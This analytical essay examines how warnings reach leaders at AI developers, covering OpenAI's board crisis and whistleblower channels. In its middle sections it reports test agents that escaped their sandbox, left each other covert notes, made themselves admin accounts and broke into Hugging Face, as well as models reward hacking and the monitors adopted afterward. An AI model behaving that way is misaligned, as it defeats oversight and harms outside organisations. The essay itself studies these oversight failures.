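The directors' main problem was getting information rather than understanding it. Sutskever was one of the world's leading AI scientists, so at least one board member could interpret a safety test. The directors didn't need scientific expertise to understand news of an upcoming product launch, Altman's role in a fund, or a lawyer's advice.

Even with access to every record, directors might have been unable to tell whether a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is more like alchemy than chemistry, and that the safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

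Sutskever worked at the company and knew it better than the other directors did, but for much of 2023 he apparently kept his thoughts about removing Altman from board colleagues who needed to hear them. He seldom talked to Toner or McCauley that year before he raised his concerns. By then he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He held back because removal did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

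Directors who doubt what a manager has told them can usually ask the chief executive to look into it, but not when their doubt is about the chief executive himself. They can ask other executives, who report to him and may tell him about the questions. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and left Altman out because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

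The directors kept their inquiry secret from Altman, which left them with few people to ask. Sutskever's memo suggested that they talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. Talking to Kwon might have confirmed or corrected the memo's claim about the safety review, but the directors would have had to trust him not to tell Altman. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

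### Why they struggled to explain

Toner described the board's case as a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause, and acknowledged that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each incident. Such evidence can convince people who have seen all of it but sound trivial to anyone who hears only one example.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that a chief executive is deliberately misleading the board, and that each troubling incident is twice as likely if he is. One incident raises the estimate to 18%. Five independent incidents raise it to 78%, because each one doubles the odds, from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9 after the fifth. An employee who also starts at 10% but hears only about the ChatGPT incident would reach only 18% and might reasonably think the board had overreacted.

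These figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the incidents are independent. Many of the memo's examples were not independent because they relied on Murati, and if she had misjudged Altman, they could have been misleading in the same way. The directors' own experiences, such as learning about ChatGPT from Twitter, did not depend on her, but they were easier to explain as oversights.

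Publishing more examples would have helped the directors' case but might have exposed their sources. Describing the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo would have pointed to Murati as a source, and they had just made her interim chief executive. She pressed them to justify the dismissal more fully, even though she had supplied much of the material in the memo.

The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. A charity's director can defend that view in principle, since a charity exists to serve its purpose rather than to survive. But Toner was speaking to people who were trying to save the company, and the board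 had not shown them the evidence that convinced it to act.

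## Why did early warnings not reach OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 apparently didn't know about those signs, and the company restarted its tests two days later.

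OpenAI's technical report of August 26 is the best source on who knew what. The company dates many of the agents' actions to the minute, presumably from computer logs, but is much vaguer about its employees. It doesn't name any person or team that saw a warning, and it quotes none of their messages.

The "message board" in the table was a shared software service where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for each other.

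| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff saw or learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a cyber test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
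| July 7 | No new warning that OpenAI mentions | Restarted cyber tests |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a security breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's own investigation | Told Hugging Face |
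| July 21 | OpenAI's agents were responsible | Told the public |

### The sighting in late May

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team at OpenAI knew, but the company's security leaders apparently didn't. The team may have told a manager, reported a bug or told nobody.

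The team may well have misjudged how much the sighting mattered. AI models often cheat in training and tests by scoring well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, most of the cheating it found was models looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Someone who sees this every week could easily mistake an unauthorised internet connection for another routine case, much as NASA's staff got used to damaged seals and loose foam.

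Another plausible explanation is that no rule clearly required staff to escalate what they saw. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it has not said what the plan required of an employee who saw agents passing notes. It is now writing rules that require staff to escalate "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" and attempts to get around boundaries. That fairly describes what the team saw in May, which suggests the old plan didn't clearly cover it. But companies sometimes spell out an existing rule because staff ignored it, so the new rules are only moderate evidence that one was missing.

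Responsibility may also have been divided. A researcher might see agents leaving each other notes as a quirk of training, while a security engineer might see a network breach. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

There is no direct evidence that anyone was afraid to speak, but a company would be unlikely to publish such evidence about itself. The team may have stayed silent just because it was waiting for solid data.

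### The alert on June 27

It is harder to blame the June decision on a lack of information. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for open entry points. Responders investigated, found the message board, and worked out that agents in a cyber test were using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, but they saw no need to stop the test.

Perhaps finding the cause reassured them. A port sweep normally suggests an intruder, but this one came from the company's own test, in which agents were supposed to attack things. Once they knew OpenAI wasn't under attack, they may not have asked whether the agents were still confined to their test. The answer to that question would have been more worrying.

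The responders also seem to have missed the administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves on the shared service a day earlier. OpenAI says its staff found an unauthorised account on July 5, but does not mention anyone finding one in June. The advice to carry on may therefore have been a reasonable response to an incomplete investigation.

It is unclear who decided to let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff determined that it did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, which implies that somebody else received the advice. If that was the team running the test, at least one more group learned about the message board and let the agents continue.

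The responders did investigate and give an opinion, so fear doesn't explain the advice very well. It could help explain why they went no further, for instance if they expected trouble for interrupting researchers' work. Settling this would require accounts from the people involved or their messages from that day.

### The restart on July 7

By July 5 the security leaders knew they had a serious problem. The shared service had failed late on July 4, a Saturday and Independence Day, and responders had found signs that someone had taken it over. WIRED noted that OpenAI did not explain why the alert came only the day after the outage. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, when fewer senior people are usually available to consult. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI does not discuss it.

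The leaders apparently did not know that the agents had been communicating with one another. OpenAI said that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This could mean that nobody told them (an access gap), or that the fact was in their briefing and they didn't see why it mattered (a comprehension gap). Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, was more definite in a post that WIRED quoted, writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

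Accounts of what happened to the agents' message board conflict. After OpenAI staff described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July and revoked their ability to post. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a later post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI describes the clearing of the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

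If Fortune was right and the people in charge knew about the messages, they restarted the tests despite the warning, and the main problem was not that warnings were filtered out on the way up. OpenAI's version is more detailed and came after a longer investigation, so it is probably more reliable. But it is also more favorable to the leaders, and it comes from the company they help run.

By OpenAI's account, the warning may have failed to reach other employees as well as leaders. The June and July investigations were only eight days apart and concerned the same service. An employee who looked up recent incidents involving that service would presumably have found the earlier one. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone looked, or whether the same people were on duty both times.

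The leaders based the repair on what they knew and treated the problem as a security flaw. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker. These steps would have been sensible if one agent had found the flaw by chance, but they did little about agents that had spent weeks learning to look for such flaws and share them. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. If the leaders had known about the message board, they might have kept the tests off for longer, or they might have judged it unimportant, as the on-call staff had in June.

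OpenAI also hasn't said who approved the restart. The leaders it mentions in its account are those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The company doesn't say whether Sam Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee heard anything before July 19.

### When the news did travel

News moved quickly after the alert on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They found the link to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made it public the day after that. Teams from across the company reported regularly to its executives during the response.

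Staff could therefore reach the company's leaders when they thought the news was serious enough. This makes it seem more likely that they had stayed silent earlier because they misjudged the importance of what they knew than because they feared their bosses. But by July 20 the executives would very likely have found out anyway, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Simon expected subordinates to speak up in that situation, so the fact that they did doesn't rule out fear as the reason for their earlier silence.

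On July 17, OpenAI's leaders asked Hugging Face whether their company was among the victims, which is some evidence that they weren't hiding what they knew. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its agents' part in the breach until a week after it happened.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, published the same day, it accepted more of the blame, writing that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the incident.

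The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will set severity levels, with a required response for each, and define which behaviours staff must escalate. It will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. In August, much of this was not yet in place.

OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in evaluations. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

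This reverses the burden of proof, which in June, as before the Challenger launch, fell on anyone who wanted to stop. Suppose an unnecessary pause wastes one day of testing and a missed breach does as much harm as losing 200 days. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but an engineer who calls a breach "very unlikely" could easily mean a chance higher than 0.5%.

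The rule still depends on what staff count as a false positive. A responder who traces an alert to one of the company's own tests, as responders did in June, might dismiss it as a false alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But responders had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, and the test continued.

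OpenAI's description of the plan also gives no deadline for telling the chief executive or the board. The company says its safety governance bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, reviewed its response to the incident. A rule that brings the right engineers together would help a great deal, but directors could still be the last to hear about a warning.

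### Decisions that nobody outside has examined

WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives about it. A spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier, and said it was still working on coordination. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's account raised more questions than it answered.

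Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour, but their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose who investigated and what they saw. This objection matters especially for the employees' decisions, because almost the only evidence about them is OpenAI's own account.

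Better evidence probably exists. The team that saw the message board in May may have written about it, and the on-call staff presumably kept a record of their advice in June. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. In August, 29 House Democrats also asked the company how it had monitored its agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

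### How Anthropic and Meta found out

Anthropic found similar incidents only because it checked its own records after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching records of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all cyber tests that day. By the next day, they had identified three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30.

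The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to Anthropic, nobody at the company or at Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had realised that the models could reach the internet, so there was no warning to ignore. The evidence was in the records of six test runs. Anthropic concedes that watching the tests live or reading the records more thoroughly could have exposed the problem sooner. Clearer escalation rules would not have helped much, because staff hadn't noticed the problem.

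Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed both Meta's and Anthropic's incidents to configuration errors. Irregular was also Meta's testing partner, so Anthropic's discovery may have prompted the check that exposed Meta's incident, although Meta could have found it independently. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. On August 7, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Mark Zuckerberg in a letter when and how Meta had first detected the activity, and whether anyone there had been watching the test.

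## What happens when staff go outside the chain of command?

An employee whose manager won't pass on a warning can take it to the board, colleagues who might sign a joint letter, a regulator, an outside safety group or a journalist. The employee can also resign and make the warning public. Audiences further from the company know less about the evidence, and telling them usually puts the employee at greater risk.

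Going around a manager helps only if the manager was the obstacle. At OpenAI, some warnings apparently reached executives. The New York Times reported that, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman and wrote that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

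If the story is right, what went wrong that summer was only partly due to information being filtered on its way to executives. They may not have known that agents were leaving each other notes, but they had heard that nobody was watching the tests closely enough, and they weighed that concern against a launch date.

### The board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. After a major security incident, he sent the board a memo he had written arguing that the company needed better protection against spies, especially Chinese ones. According to a summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with directors. He also says that when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired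 rather than warned again.

OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked information. He says he shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information he was supposed to have leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). OpenAI later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

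Outsiders can't tell which version is right. If Aschenbrenner's is right, the directors had more reason to worry than he did, because managers had punished an employee for contacting the board through a channel that managers didn't control.

An anonymous hotline is a less risky way to reach a company's leaders, and OpenAI had created one by June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The best evidence on hotlines comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). It uses more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies, to compare how heavily American public companies used their hotlines with what happened to those companies later. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years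 and paid 20.4% less in settlements, according to Stubben and Welch's 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review.

A director might therefore be wrong to take few hotline reports as good news. But the study can't show that hotlines prevent trouble, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and get sued less. Most reports to corporate hotlines are about matters such as harassment or expenses, which a human resources department knows how to investigate, but someone with technical knowledge would have to assess a report that testers didn't try hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities.

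Anonymity also offers less protection in a small team. If five people saw a transcript and one of them reports it, their manager can make a good guess at who it was.

### A joint letter

Signing a letter with colleagues spreads the risk of speaking up, but until 2024 OpenAI had an effective way to keep former staff from signing one. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, resigned that April, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he understood that he would lose his vested equity, the stake he had already earned, if he didn't sign within 60 days. The stake was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

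Vox published documents about the exit agreements in May 2024, and OpenAI promised to change the agreements. Altman said he had not known that the company could take back vested equity. If that is true, the chief executive did not know about a rule that discouraged former employees from telling anyone what they had seen. Kokotajlo found it worrying that leaders who had approved such policies claimed not to know about them.

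On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Their most contested request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

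All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which fits the letter's complaint about retaliation. But four people are a tiny fraction of the staff, and most of the others may not have shared the complaint.

Platformer objected that the group offered few details. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's one specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signatories from saying more, but one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about and had signed to support the principle. The letter was more a request for better channels than a warning, and a director who read it would have learned almost nothing new about any model.

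*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, had far more support. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of them, roughly a third, were from OpenAI.

A large petition is fairly safe to sign because a company can hardly fire 394 people for the same signature. It also gives leaders a rough count of how many staff share a concern, which they can't easily get from managers' summaries. But the text has to be general enough for 1,100 people to agree with, so Altman could not have learned from a petition of that size what the team at OpenAI saw in May.

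### A regulator

An employee with specific evidence may do better to take it privately to a government official. Legal protection depends on what they report, and most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts.

Going outside the chain of command to report lawbreaking works well for fraud, because the law defines fraud and an investigator can compare the accounts with the definition. But suppose a tester thinks a model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a disaster, and the company releases it anyway. No law sets a maximum for that probability, so the tester may have nothing illegal to report. If the tester waits until the disaster has happened, there will be illegal conduct to report, but it will be too late for a warning.

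Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face breach by imagining an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. It is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal act that covers serious dangers applies only to government employees, and most states protect private employees only when they report legal violations.

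Three measures try to close the gap.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
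| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | In force |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a version attached to a defence bill adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | People inside the company or government bodies | Proposed |

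SB 53 covers dangerous conduct that is otherwise lawful, but only if it poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into one company's servers does much less harm than that, so an employee would have to argue that the same weakness could lead to something far worse.

Employees in California can also report their company for breaking its own safety framework, but they have fewer breaches to report if the framework's promises are vague.

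*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people SB 53 protects. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered, because assessing risk isn't part of the job. The researcher could still report a crime under California's general whistleblower law.

European Union law covers more reports of AI risk because it makes more conduct illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee can report a failure to do so as a breach without showing that a disaster is likely. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United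 States, where the directive will seldom help them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would best fit the problem of protecting staff who report AI risks outside the chain of command. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August, and they apparently remain so. The Act would cover reports of "substantial and specific" danger. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, including for warnings made before any harm occurs. It would still have to be decided whether a danger with a 2% chance of occurring counts as substantial.

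Legal protection also depends on establishing why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is hard to prove in a case like this. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof to the company once a protected employee shows that a disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

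### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what it costs them

Employees expose more corporate fraud than most of the professionals whose job is to detect it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator of financial markets, exposed 7%.

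Among the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Some companies would presumably dispute these accounts. The study also couldn't include frauds that nobody exposed, or the employees who knew about them and kept quiet.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can claim a share of the money it recovers, which makes reporting far more lucrative in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in industries where such claims were rarely possible. The gap is large, although the industries also differ in other ways.

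A similar scheme proposed to the New York City Council would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The fines would have to be large to persuade many employees to come forward. If they were capped at $1 million, as under SB 53, and whistleblowers received 30%, the most that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, an employee would earn at most $300,000 for exposing one violation, compared with the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share.

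### An outside safety group

Safety researchers at AI companies regularly talk to outside specialists, often because their employer wants them to. In October 2026, news that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff started a bitter dispute over when such conversations break a confidence.

Tomek Korbak worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable to monitors and was the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and was organising commitments across companies to keep models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. When the news broke on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

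A week later they published a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the firings and what the company had said about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier.

Their explanations of their own cases differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter maintains that he tried to follow the rules of an unprecedented investigation while the company was still writing them.
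- Balesni says he acted in coordination with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

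All three deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on September 1 about Astra and how hard it was to monitor. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this the next day, stating that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also praised their work and willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and did not link the firings to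 METR or Hugging Face.

It came out later that month that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as Constantin described. Greenblatt had helped to lead the independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

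Many people use disappearing messages routinely, especially if they are security-minded, though using them could also be a sign of concealment. The messages are a problem for both sides here because they may have erased the evidence of what the researchers shared.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information involved, who received it or which rule each person broke. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no reason more specific than a breach of trust. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until November 13 to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, including the privacy of the people concerned, but privacy is a weaker reason here because all three have published their own versions.

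Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have fired the three only to enforce a legitimate rule about sensitive information, but the firings could still have frightened other staff who didn't know what the rule covered. Two of the three had been close to an investigation that embarrassed the company, so colleagues would notice the coincidence whatever the motive.

Even slightly more reluctance to speak up would matter. In the earlier four-layer example, if fear cut each layer's chance of passing on a warning from 80% to 70%, the board's chance of hearing it would fall from 41% to 24%. Nobody has published a measurement of how willing OpenAI's staff were to speak up before and after October.

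The researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. A clear rule would also help the company by making a real breach easier to prove. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext for restricting outside auditors. On September 12, Altman had promised these auditors ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

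### The press and public resignation

Journalists can sometimes get a result that internal complaints can't. OpenAI changed its exit agreements only after Vox wrote about them. That story was unusually well suited to the press, because the documents were enough to prove it and readers needed no technical knowledge to see the problem.

A technical story is harder to control once it is public. Korbak and colleagues, who work on safety, wrote that the Information article, based on a leak about safety, undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

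Staff can take their concerns public by resigning, without leaking documents. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

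Coxon's account was more opinion and prediction than evidence from inside the company, and Anthropic's leaders seem to have known most of it already. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

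Coxon had little upward filtering to get around. He and Amodei disagreed mainly about what to do, so better reporting inside Anthropic would not have settled their disagreement. His posts were news to the public and to politicians, including the New York City Council, which invited him to testify four weeks later.

Earlier departures had more modest effects. When Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, publicly criticized the company as he left in May 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman replied with a post defending its approach to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Most internal memos don't get a public answer from the chief executive, but such an answer means little unless something changes.

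A resignation is persuasive because the employee sacrifices something. An article in Lawfare argued that people who take AI risk seriously would leave a safety job at a leading developer only if they had concluded that the company was no longer committed to the work. By the same argument, those who leave give up the best position from which to notice and report the next danger. Coxon could describe Anthropic as it was in September, but he won't see the test results for its next model. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may be less inclined to object, and the chief executive would then hear less disagreement.

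### The case for confidentiality

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections in principle but thought the Right to Warn letter was a serious mistake. He argued that publishing a developer's confidential information can be dangerous even when the motive is good, and that the signatories' proposal would let safety staff publish it on their own judgement. In his view, AI companies had let employees speak publicly about their fears of catastrophe for years because the companies trusted them not to share secrets. thezvi doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what staff could say.

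Achiam has a point about the danger. A memo about weak security, like the details of Astra's browser attacks, can help the wrong people. If an employee publishes one to warn the public, spies can also read it and learn where the weaknesses are.

Leaks could also reduce how much information is shared inside the company. If executives fear that any tester might publish a result, they will probably show results to fewer people, and some of the people they exclude would have objected. Outside evaluators would also learn less, since a company that expects leaks has a good reason to give METR a summary instead of the records.

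These arguments are strong reasons not to publish, but much weaker reasons not to write to a director, who already has a duty to protect the company's secrets, or to a regulator that can handle them securely. The Right to Warn signatories partly accepted this, agreeing that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent expert body, staff should use it before going public.

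## How much do technical staff know that their leaders do not?

Anonymous hotlines, whistleblower laws and direct lines to the board are useful only if staff know something important that their leaders don't. Staff usually know more about what happened in a test or an incident. But they often disagree with one another about what a result means, and there is little evidence that they predict the future of AI better than well-informed outsiders. A leader who treats every staff opinion as inside knowledge will give some opinions too much weight.

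### Facts about tests and incidents

Details that seem too dull for a summary can change what a score means. In July 2026 the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program using one particular flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. A model that didn't cheat could therefore score at most 60% to 70%. An executive who saw a score of 65% might think the model could improve a lot, when it had solved nearly every solvable task. A score of 90% would look impressive but would probably mean that the model had cheated, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check which flaw the model had used.

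Technical staff have a clear advantage over their leaders in access to evidence, although each staff member sees only part of it. Sometimes nobody has looked at the evidence, as happened with the three break-ins by Anthropic's models.

Leaders also know things that testers don't, such as what competitors are planning or what a government has told the company about likely attackers. A tester may know that a model can write a working attack, but the harm the attack would do depends partly on who wants to use it.

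### What a result means

Specialists with the same evidence can reach different conclusions. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It warned, in a post that OpenAI had to approve, that the result depended heavily on its analysts' choices. A leader who receives only the final number cannot tell that another competent analyst might have produced a different one.

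In November 2026, experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI's contribution a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR, which had just published an investigation of Anthropic's research, but she did not work on that investigation.

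*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the uncertainty is proportionally even on both sides, the middle of that range is √(1.3 × 3), or about 1.97, so the chance that the true figure is above 2 is close to a half. Both "already crossed" and "may imminently meet" are reasonable descriptions, although the policy also counts acceleration that the company only expects, which favours Cotra's reading. A director would learn more from the estimate and its range than from either description.

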